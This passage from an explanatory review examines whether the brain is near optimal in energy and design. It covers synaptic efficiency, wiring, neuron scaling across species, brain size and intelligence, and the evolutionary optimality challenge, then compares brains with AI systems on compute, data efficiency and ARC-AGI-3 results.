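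The giant synapse in the thalamus is also unusual, because a typical cortical cell combines weak signals from thousands of synapses. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) repeated the test at the next stage of the visual pathway, where fibres from the thalamus reach the visual cortex. They first simulated one cortical cell in 360 compartments, with background signals arriving through about 2,800 synapses. Three more synapses represented the single thalamic fibre they were testing, which contributed only about half a bit a second to the cell's output after they subtracted noise. When they scaled all the thalamic synapses up and down together, bits per unit of energy peaked at the normal strength.

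They then recorded from real cells in rat brain slices, injecting simulated background signals while they stimulated one thalamic fibre. Raising or lowering the conductance again reduced efficiency. But the background signals in these recordings were only excitatory, and leaving inhibition out of the simulation had moved the peak slightly below the normal strength. The best strength for a synapse therefore depends on the cell's other inputs, which the experimenter chooses in a slice experiment.

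### Why synapses are noisy

Many synapses often fail to pass a spike on. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* notes that cells are capable of more precise transmission, and raises the question of why more synapses don't use it. One answer, from work on the eye, is that adding synapses between two cells would average out the noise but use more energy per bit. Under Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, doubling the number of synapses doubles the energy but adds at most half a bit to each reading, if the noise at each synapse is random and independent.

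Stone (2026), in *Efficient Coding Predicts Synaptic Conductance*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain how efficiency fell on either side of the peak in the 2015 experiment. Suppose a synapse has *n* sites that can release a packet of chemical, and each does so with probability *p* when a spike arrives. The variance of the response, relative to the square of its average size, is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-p}{np}$$

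With one site and *p* = 0.5 this equals 1. With ten such sites it falls to 0.1. Stone takes from Malkin and colleagues the finding that synapses in five published datasets are about as precise as their energy budgets allow, with the greatest possible precision (1/σ²) rising as the fifth power of energy. He assumes that energy rises in proportion to conductance and puts both relationships into Shannon's formula. If *G* is conductance as a multiple of its normal value, efficiency is then proportional to

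$$\frac{\log(1 + cG^{2.5})}{G}$$

This curve accounts for about 75% of the variation in the average efficiencies that Harris and colleagues measured. When Stone let the exponent vary, the best fit was 2.45, close to the 2.5 that the theory requires.

Stone describes the curve as having no free parameters, but he sets *c* to about 8.3 so that the peak falls at the normal conductance. The fit therefore tests how quickly efficiency falls away from the peak, but not where the peak is. The location seems less certain, because the measured 4.7 bits per spike that he cites would make *c* about 25, and the formula would then peak at a little under two-thirds of the normal conductance.

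### Energy for computing and energy for communicating

A single synapse is a small part of a neuron's energy budget, and Levy and Calvert extend the search for an optimum to the whole cortex. They rely on a distinction between communication and computation, which Balasubramanian (2021) explains in *Brain power*, a commentary on their paper. Communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns an input into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating a hidden quantity from its inputs and encoding the estimate in the time between its spikes.

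Earlier researchers had mostly divided the brain's energy use by cellular process. According to Balasubramanian, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin attributed about 80% of it to neural signalling and the effects of released chemicals on receiving cells. Levy and Calvert instead divide it by purpose. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their paper, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, the 35-fold ratio in the published title. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), an earlier version, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. The estimate for computation halved between drafts, while the estimate for communication stayed near 4 watts.

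A neuron uses a lot of energy to send a spike, whatever the spike conveys, so it can get more bits per joule by gathering many inputs before it fires. When communication uses most of the energy, extra computation adds little to the total. Levy and Calvert's theory provides two ways to predict *N*, the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron, which give 2,500 and 2,000. These results are close for such a rough calculation, but both are predictions, according to the preprint, so their agreement shows only that the theory is internally consistent. Comparing them with a count of the inputs that fire a living neuron would be a harder test.

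The energy figures are also consistent with Levy and Calvert's conclusion that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times as much energy as the physical ideal. In the 2020 version, they estimate that a neuron computes a little over 7 bits a second. If 19 billion cortical neurons each compute at this rate and share 0.1 watts, each bit takes about 7.5 × 10^-13 joules, or 250 million times the Landauer limit.

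Both results can be true of the same neuron. Levy and Calvert first compare it with other neurons that would also have to signal with spikes, send them down long axons and gather noisy inputs through synapses. It may be close to the best of these. They then compare it with an ideal device that has none of these constraints, and it does very badly.

The size of the gap also depends on where researchers draw the line between computing and communicating. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) drew it inside the neuron. They attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication, which cuts the energy counted as computation by a factor of 50,000, and they predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the physical limit. In another paper, Levy defined computation differently and placed a neuron a factor of 10^8 from the limit.

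### How short the wiring is

If communication uses most of the energy, brains should benefit from short connections. *Making BREAD*, a 2019 review of what AI designers might borrow from biology, describes several ways brains save energy. They pack their wiring in three dimensions, whereas most chips are flat. They connect nearby neurons densely and distant ones sparsely, but a signal can get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps. Insulated long-distance fibres make up about half of the human brain but use less energy than the tissue that holds the cell bodies and dendrites.

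Testing whether neurons are arranged to minimise wiring requires a complete map of their connections. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have mapped how they connect. In 2006, Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii kept the connections among 279 of these neurons fixed and calculated where each neuron should sit to minimise wiring. Most of the real neurons were close to their calculated positions. Some were far away, which the researchers suggested might be due to those neurons' special roles or the way axons find their targets as the worm grows.

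Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag published a much less favourable result the same year. They kept the worm's connections and used a computer to swap neurons among the existing positions. The best layout they found needed 48% less wire. The same method reduced the wire between 95 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex by 32%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and her colleagues mainly asked how far a typical neuron is from its best position, while Kaiser and Hilgetag added up all the wire, and a few long connections can account for a large part of that total.

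Long connections also shorten the routes that signals take. Kaiser and Hilgetag compared the real networks with artificial ones that had only the shortest possible connections, and signals in the artificial networks had to pass through more neurons. For example, in a row of 100 neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, the wiring is 99 spacings long and a signal needs 99 steps to go from end to end. One extra wire joining the two ends doubles the total length but cuts the longest route to 50 steps. At 10 milliseconds a step, it saves about half a second, which could matter a great deal to an animal under attack.

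Brains could also save space by making axons thinner, but noise limits how far this can go. A spike starts when enough sodium channels open together, and single channels sometimes open by chance. One chance opening barely changes the voltage in a thick axon, but in a very thin one it can start a spike that carries no message. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that these false spikes would make axons useless below about 0.1 micrometres in diameter. The necessary proteins could fit into an axon 0.06 micrometres wide, which would take up about a third as much space as one of 0.1 micrometres. In published anatomical measurements, the thinnest axons that carry spikes are between 0.08 and 0.1 micrometres wide.

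This is one of the best matches between a calculated limit and a measured brain, and the calculation relies on the known behaviour of channels instead of a judgement about what the brain is for. The limit applies only to the thinnest axons, and many others are much thicker, which lets them carry spikes faster. It also comes from using protein channels, so a metal wire of the same width would not have it.

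### How dendrites could save on communication

Each branch of a real neuron's dendrites can process its own inputs before the cell combines the results. Neuroscientists have long thought that this makes a neuron more capable than the simple units in artificial neural networks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, argue that the main benefit is fewer messages between neurons.

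An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and sends out the result. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, each neuron has *K* branches. Every branch does its own addition and applies its own function, and the neuron then sends out a single total. A layer of *D* ordinary neurons with *D* inputs has *D*² adjustable weights. A layer of *M* branched neurons with *M* inputs has *KM*². For the two to have the same number of weights,

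$$M = \frac{D}{\sqrt{K}}$$

With 16 branches per neuron, the layer needs only a quarter as many neurons and sends out a quarter as many signals.

The researchers rebuilt ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with branched neurons and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the number of weights held constant, the branched networks were about as accurate as the ordinary one until they had fewer than a quarter of its neurons. The pattern was the same after the researchers removed 85% of the weights. Branches therefore reduced the traffic between layers without making the networks more capable for a given number of weights. Reducing this traffic can save a lot of energy on a chip. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

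The evidence about real brains is less direct. The team scattered simulated synapses across a square or through a cube and calculated the shortest branching wire that would reach them. Networks of branched neurons needed less wire. But the calculation leaves out the energy needed to carry signals along the dendrites to the cell body, because the researchers had too little biological data to estimate it. The results plausibly explain why neurons have active dendrites, and they fit Levy and Calvert's high estimate of the energy used for communication, but nobody has yet measured the saving in an animal.

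### Choosing the objective after the fact

A determined researcher can nearly always find some objective that makes a brain look optimal. The synapse in the thalamus loses four-fifths of the information that reaches it, so it does poorly on bits per second, but it does well on bits per ATP. The worm's nervous system does poorly on total wire but better on the number of steps between neurons. If those second measures had failed too, a researcher could have tried resistance to injury or ease of growth. A researcher could also keep the same objective and adjust a single quantity. In the synapse calculation, a larger fixed energy use *F* always raises the best conductance, so a researcher free to choose *F* could explain a wide range of synapses as optimal.

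The best protection is to choose an objective first and then apply it to something new. Bits per unit of energy has passed this test several times. Before 2015, theorists had used it to explain why neurons fire so rarely and why synapses so often fail to release their chemicals. Harris and colleagues then applied it to currents in the receiving cell and, in 2019, to a very different synapse, where the result could easily have been different.

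Even so, these experiments cover two connections in the visual pathway of one species, and the same laboratory did much of the work on both. Harris and colleagues say they don't know whether the rule holds for all excitatory synapses, though they expect it to be widespread. They also discuss some extreme cases. Where a nerve meets a muscle, a single input produces a highly reliable response, and they suggest that this kind of connection uses no more resources than reliability requires. In the cerebellum, which helps control movement, learning turns off about 85% of one type of synapse, and they suggest that energy is an important constraint there. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a principle that can explain both a connection that almost never fails and one that is mostly switched off is hard to disprove.

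The synapse experiments also changed only one thing at a time. Making the current larger or smaller, with the rest of the cell unchanged, reduced efficiency, which is evidence of a local optimum. A cell with larger currents but fewer synapses, or with different channels, might be more efficient, but these experiments couldn't have detected that.

Bits are also an incomplete measure of what a brain achieves. The calculation counts telling apart two patterns of moving leaves the same as telling a leaf from a hawk. The problem is worse for a whole mind, because a poor method of reasoning can waste nearly all the energy it uses even if every synapse involved is perfectly efficient. Tests of synapses and axons therefore provide very little evidence about how close human reasoning is to the best possible.

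The result most relevant to enhancement may be that the synapse in the thalamus could carry four times as much information, but would need much more energy to do so. If currents in receiving cells account for a quarter of the brain's 20 watts, increasing them twelvefold everywhere would add 55 watts, more than half of what the whole body uses at rest. Very large currents also disabled the sodium channels in about 30% of the cells that Harris and colleagues tested, and firing declined again. The researchers warn that a synapse with too many receptors could also need more ATP than the cell can supply locally.

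## Comparisons across species and people: whether biology has room to improve

Natural selection has produced brains ranging from less than a gram in a mouse to several kilograms in a whale. People also differ from one another, modestly in brain size and much more in ability. Both kinds of variation are evidence about whether a living brain could do better than the typical human one, but many things vary at once, so the causes are hard to separate.

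### How brains gain neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by breaking tissue down into a liquid and counting the loose cell nuclei in it. *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces her main finding that the human brain has an ordinary mix of cells for a primate but a remarkable number of neurons.

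She explains the evidence in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), which draws on counts from more than 30 species. If *M* is the mass of a brain and *N* its number of neurons, then roughly

$$M_{\text{rodent}} \propto N^{1.5}, \qquad M_{\text{primate}} \propto N^{1.0}$$

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times heavier. A rodent brain scaled up to 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain of that weight.

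The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cerebral cortex to those in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is normal for a primate and not the highest. By these counts, the human brain is a larger version of a monkey's. The counts give no reason to think that a primate brain couldn't have more than the human's 86 billion neurons, although they don't measure differences in how neurons connect.

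Human neurons also use about as much energy as those of other species, so energy efficiency per neuron doesn't explain why humans are more capable than mice. Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species and found about the same figure in each, around 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. For a human brain, that comes to 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, which is at the top of the usual range.

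The total number of neurons turned out to be a poor guide to ability. Herculano-Houzel's chapter predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion in the African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has 17 to 21 billion, using her estimate that it holds 20–25% of the total. Cortical neurons may well be the better measure, but the simpler measure's failure in its first big test is a reason for caution.

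### Longer wires and Hofman's limit

Hofman thinks that adding neurons to a primate brain will eventually stop being useful because of the wiring needed to connect them. Grey matter contains cell bodies and their local connections, while white matter consists of long-distance fibres. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman finds that grey matter grows as the 0.985 power of brain volume and white matter as the 1.241 power, so white matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. It makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's.

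If each of the brain's *U* units had its own wire to every other, the brain would need *U*(*U* − 1) wires, so doubling the units would roughly quadruple the wiring. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to only about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps.

Signals still have farther to travel in a larger brain. Doubling a brain's volume makes it 26% wider, so a signal travelling at the same speed takes 26% longer to cross it. Thicker axons with more insulation could offset the delay, but they take up space and make the brain larger again. Large brains may therefore have to keep fast processing local. Hofman suggests this could be why functions such as language tend to develop in one hemisphere.

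He turns the growth rates into a limit by subtracting grey and white matter from the total:

$$S(V) = V - aV^{0.985} - bV^{1.241}$$

Here *V* is the volume of the brain and *S* is the volume left for everything below the cortex, including the cerebellum and brain stem. *S* peaks at 366 cubic centimetres when *V* is about 3,575 cubic centimetres, then falls to zero when *V* is about 8,750, where the brain would be only cortex and its wiring. If *a* and *b* are set to reproduce the peak, the formula also gives the 8,750 figure and a white matter share of 36% at human brain size, so the model is consistent with itself and with the human brain.

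The location of the maximum is much less certain because it depends heavily on the white matter exponent. Hofman gives this exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020. Changing it by twice that margin, while keeping the values at human size fixed, puts the maximum anywhere from about 2,800 to 5,200 cubic centimetres. Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest a much lower exponent. She finds that as the cortex grows, a smaller fraction of its neurons send axons into the white matter, and that white matter increases as the 1.114 power of the number of cortical neurons. Primate brain volume is nearly proportional to neuron number, so 1.114 can roughly replace 1.241. This moves the maximum to around 30,000 cubic centimetres, a larger brain than any primate could carry.

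Hofman also assumes that a brain's processing capacity peaks when *S* does, because a brain with less tissue below the cortex would be worse at integrating information. That is possible, but the cortex is still growing when *S* peaks, and the formula includes no measure of processing.

Other researchers have reached similar sizes by different methods. Nerve fibres enter each fold of the cortex through an opening at its base. Prothero and Sundsten calculated that the total area of these openings would start to shrink once the brain exceeded 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick modelled signal speed and connectivity, and estimated that the human brain's processing ability is 20–30% below the best possible. On their figures, a brain of about twice the volume would reach that maximum, adding 25–43% to its processing ability, which is a real gain but a small one for twice the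 tissue.

Much larger brains exist. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* gives 5 to 10 kilograms for certain whales. These animals show that Hofman's limit applies to one body plan. They don't refute him, because his equations describe only monkeys, apes and humans, and he allows that new brain structures could evolve. The elephant's enormous number of cerebellar neurons shows that it has not run out of room below the cortex. The case for diminishing returns in primates is fairly good, but Hofman's claim that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence goes further than his numbers support.

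### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains score only slightly higher on cognitive tests, so size seems to matter less within our species than it does across primates. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and test scores among 40 college students, but Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, note that estimates fell as samples grew. Their study of 13,608 British adults, which controlled for height and social background, found 0.19. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.24 from a pooled analysis of more than 8,000 people, rising to 0.31 for healthy adults only and 0.39 for the studies with the best tests.

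One of the largest single samples comes from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) had brain scans and at least one cognitive test score for 18,426 people aged 44 to 81. They combined four tests, covering reasoning, speed and attention, into a single measure of general intelligence. After correcting for age and sex, they found that this measure correlated with brain volume at 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300).

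Volume accounts for 7.6% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. Several measures of grey and white matter together explained 5.4% of the differences in middle age and 13.6% in older people. The rest could come from fine wiring, brain chemistry, education or errors in the tests. Each point in the main scans covers a cubic millimetre, which contains tens of thousands of cortical neurons, so most of the detail that might matter is invisible.

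A comparison between the sexes also shows that brain volume determines little about intelligence. Men's brains are larger on average, by 1.41 standard deviations in the figure Cox and colleagues cite. If volume raised scores at the rate implied by its correlation with IQ, men would score about 6 points higher than women on average, but studies find little or no difference. Other features of the brain must compensate, so people can reach the same level of ability with noticeably less tissue.

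Ability also varies much more than brain size does. In this sample, a person one standard deviation above the average brain volume has a brain 21% larger than someone one standard deviation below it. On a test that gives people 60 seconds to match symbols to numbers, a person one standard deviation above the average score gets about 24 correct matches, 76% more than the roughly 14 for someone one standard deviation below it. Part of that gap is due to age, and nobody measured the participants' brain energy use. But if energy use roughly follows volume, people who differ greatly in mental speed have brains that use nearly the same amount of power.

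These results make brain size look like a weak target for enhancement. An extra 111 cubic centimetres, one standard deviation, goes with about 4 more IQ points. Even if the larger brain caused the whole difference and the trend stayed linear, gaining 30 points would take about 800 cubic centimetres, much more than the space taken up by whatever separates most high scorers from low scorers.

### What von Neumann's brain can show

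Supporters of enhancement often cite John von Neumann, a mathematician who did foundational work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design. His speed of thought astonished other leading scientists. As far as anyone knows, his brain was fairly ordinary in size, had ordinary neurons and ran on about 20 watts. If so, the typical brain performs well below what human biology allows, at least in the kinds of work he was good at. This conclusion rests on an actual person, so calculations about ion channels can't overturn it.

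Von Neumann also had private tutors and a wealthy, educated family, so his biology may not fully explain his abilities. They could have depended on a rare combination of traits that would be hard to reproduce or would have drawbacks in most people. These objections reduce the gap that biology has to explain, but it's hard to believe they remove it, since plenty of other children had excellent tutors and didn't develop comparable abilities.

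We can learn much less from his example about how far above him biology could go. Suppose ability follows a bell curve. One person in a million is at least 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and one in a billion is at least 6. Searching a thousand times as many people therefore raises the record by only 1.25 standard deviations. The highest ability observed so far depends partly on how many people have lived, and it could be far below the biological maximum.

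Intelligence seems to depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which is why researchers can add them up into polygenic scores. Nobody has ever had nearly all the favourable variants, and von Neumann's achievements don't show what would happen if someone did. That person might be far more intelligent than he was, or the benefits might stop adding up because the brain had reached limits on energy or wiring.

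### The first species to build a civilisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, because the first species able to start one would do so before evolution had time to produce anything smarter. If he is right, human intelligence is close to the minimum needed for such a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the maximum that biology allows.

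Herculano-Houzel estimates from the volumes of fossil skulls that *Australopithecus* and its relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* about 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* 76 to 90 billion. Brains had therefore reached their modern size hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. If there was a threshold, crossing it must have taken something besides neurons, such as a change in wiring, language, or a population large enough to keep inventions from being lost.

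Bostrom's argument is stronger for the period since farming began, about 10,000 years ago. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) calculates that a mutation that improves reproductive success by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. Only about 400 generations have passed since the first farms, so a mutation would have needed an advantage of more than 2% to spread as far. Human brains have had very little time to adapt to writing or mathematics.

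The usual reply is that natural selection should have removed most of the brain's inefficiency over millions of years. The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, so anyone whose brain did the same work on less food would have been more likely to survive a famine.

This is a good argument about efficiency, but Bostrom's argument is about ability, and an efficient brain can still have limited ability. Natural selection could have made each neuron use about as little energy as a living cell can, while limiting the number of neurons to what a forager could feed. Herculano-Houzel's figures fit this, since energy use per neuron hardly changes from mice to humans while the number of neurons grows enormously. The fossil estimates also fit. They show brain size levelling off, as it would if the benefit of another billion neurons no longer outweighed the extra food and more difficult births. The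 human brain would then be optimal under the constraints of that time, which have since changed.

### If a change is good, why hasn't it evolved?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg turned this reasoning into a test for proposed enhancements, the evolutionary optimality challenge, which they updated with van der Merwe in 2021. For any supposedly beneficial change, the test is to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of good answer.

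**Changed trade-offs.** Most people in rich countries can now easily afford extra food. Herculano-Houzel's estimate of energy use per neuron implies that a brain with 10% more neurons would need an extra 52 kilocalories a day, about half a banana. The 60 billion neurons that separate modern humans from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need 360 kilocalories a day, which she doubts an ape could find in the hours available for feeding. She proposes that cooking loosened this constraint by releasing more energy from food. Hofman doesn't think energy limits brain size, but he is considering what a body could support rather than how much an ape could eat. He cites an estimate that heat and blood supply wouldn't stop growth until the brain was at least ten times larger.

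The size of a baby's brain is a similar case. A baby's head has to fit through the pelvis, and its brain uses about 60% of its energy. Caesarean sections partly remove the size limit, and plentiful food makes the energy demand easier to meet. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that slightly more brain growth before birth, or a longer period of growth afterwards, would pass their test. They may overestimate the benefit, because they give the correlation between brain size and ability as about 0.4, and using the lower UK Biobank figure would cut the expected gain by nearly a third.

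People may value some changes even if they reduce reproduction. Hofman notes that primates with larger brains mature later and reproduce more slowly. If a genetic change gave children better memories but delayed adulthood by three years, selection might well eliminate it, even though many parents would accept the delay.

Bostrom and colleagues warn against stopping at the first plausible explanation of this kind. Researchers engineered mice to have better memories, but the mice also became more sensitive to pain. If nobody can explain how an enhancement would have made our ancestors less likely to reproduce, it may cause harm that nobody has noticed yet.

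Evolution can't reach some designs because living cells can't build them. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into a continuous piece of metal, so no animal has evolved metal nerves. A signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain along an insulated axon that conducts at 100 metres a second, and 150 milliseconds along a thin, uninsulated one that conducts at 1 metre a second. In a metal wire, it would take less than a millionth of a millisecond.

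This is a convincing explanation for slow axons, but it supports adding devices to the brain or replacing neurons altogether, not genetic editing, because an edited cell still can't make wire. Faster wires alone would also help only a little. A neuron needs about 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs, so replacing the fastest axons would shorten each step by little more than a tenth.

Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change is harmful even if a larger one would help. The human appendix is a possible example. It can become fatally infected, and people might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one. Selection therefore can't shrink it gradually, though a surgeon can remove it in one operation. If some features of the brain are stuck in the same way, an engineer who could make several genetic changes at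 once might improve them. Nobody has yet identified such a set of changes for intelligence.

Powell and Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues answer that it is meant to find places where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution would only make people too cautious. Their answer covers changes that fail the challenge, but others can pass too easily. With three broad categories to choose from, an enthusiast can find a reason why almost any improvement failed to evolve, and few of these reasons can be checked against the fossil record. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the challenge can't replace clinical trials. It is much more useful for deciding which proposals to be suspicious of than for predicting how much the others would help.

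## Comparisons with AI systems: speed, learning, energy and results

AI systems are the best available examples of what is possible without the constraints on brains. But a machine that outscores people may have needed far more energy or experience to do so, and those amounts are harder to find out than the scores.

### How much computing the brain does

Hardware makers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in a format like scientific notation. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He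 thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

His main estimate counts signals between cells. He takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, has a spike reach each one 0.1 to 1 times a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each arrival:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15})\times(0.1\text{ to }1)\times(1\text{ to }100)\approx 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

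Modelling when a neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, this also comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that slower chemical signals add little.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters to thinking. One research group trained an artificial network to imitate a single neuron closely, and running enough of these networks to match a whole brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many of them do similar things, so modelling each one separately might be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

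He also tried scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, but this didn't narrow the range. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The retina also anticipates movement and adapts to the light, and artificial networks that predict its output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and scaling up the newer networks' figures gives 10^16 to 10^20.

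The same uncertainty affects comparisons of energy per operation. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Carlsmith's range gives between 2 × 10^-16 and 2 × 10^-12 joules per operation. The V100, a 2017 chip that he uses as an example, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s on about 300 watts, or 3 × 10^-12 joules per operation. The brain is therefore between 1.5 and 15,000 times as efficient as this chip. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) assumes that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, which makes it 3,000 times as efficient, but another defensible assumption would remove nearly all of that advantage.

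Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, that is enough raw computing speed to match a brain, though the chip has too little memory. Carlsmith also warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

### Learning from limited experience

Data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs, is harder to compare than energy use because people and machines rarely start with the same prior knowledge.

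People and AI systems are reasonably close in vision. *Brain Efficiency* compares their scores on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among five guesses. People score about 75% without practice and up to 95% with training. By 2021, the best networks scored around 99% using all of roughly a million labels, and some matched a trained person using a tenth of them. A person would need about 40 hours to look through those 100,000 photographs once, while a network goes through them many times. But the person has also been looking at the world since birth, and at one image a second would have seen perhaps a billion images by the age of 32.

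These networks can also apply one set of weights to every part of an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner works everywhere. Brains can't share weights directly in this way, because neurons in different places have separate synapses.

The gap is much larger in language. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 100 billion words. He puts the figure for an older person at 10 billion, but this assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Children probably encounter fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Extrapolating from the trends of the time, Cannell estimated that such models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people do to reach human performance. He suggests this is partly because a model trained only on text has to learn what words mean without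 seeing or touching anything. People can also choose what to read next, while much of the text on the internet is repetitive.

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. In the first round, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding. A child-sized amount of text therefore contains enough to learn a good deal of how language works. But passing these tests takes much less knowledge than holding a useful conversation about medicine or law. In the second round, entries that used more computing tended to score better, so designers can partly make up for a shortage of text by using more energy.

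Board games allow a more direct count. By Cannell's estimate, a professional Go player gets through about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and AlphaGo needed about ten times as many to reach champion level. A later program, AlphaZero, seems to have needed about 4 million games, since Cannell describes its training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, or 400 million positions. He argues that it matched the human figure, but he seems to have mistakenly put the total at 4 million positions, or 40,000 games. Carlsmith gives a similar figure, about 5 million games, for the related program AlphaGo Zero. Both programs seem to have needed around 100 times as many games as a professional.

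The Go programs also explored many more imaginary positions before each move than a person can. If a program learned as much as a brain from each step and took its steps a million times faster, it would master Go in about five minutes, but AlphaZero took about 30 hours. By this measure the brain is the much better learner, although the program still needs far less time than a person, who takes about ten years. Sandberg made a similar point about speed in 2016, when a network could learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby.

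### Games with no instructions

Most tests allow a model to draw on similar problems it has seen before. To make this harder, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. Between them they solved every game, though not every person solved every game they tried.

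ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect every company's models to the games. In this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself as it plays. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

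OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing AI companies because it tests them all the same way, so 62.7% is the better figure for ranking models. The 99.9% score may be a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from move to move.

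With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only players who finished the level, not those who gave up. Astra used fewer actions partly because it invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

Counting actions measures only experience within the game. It leaves out the enormous amount of other material Astra had already learned from and the human players' years of life before the games. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems at work. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra can do everything a person can.

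### Energy for the same task

ARC Prize also estimated how much energy people used on these games. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. At 20 watts, the brain used 12,000 joules per game, which would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the whole set of games.

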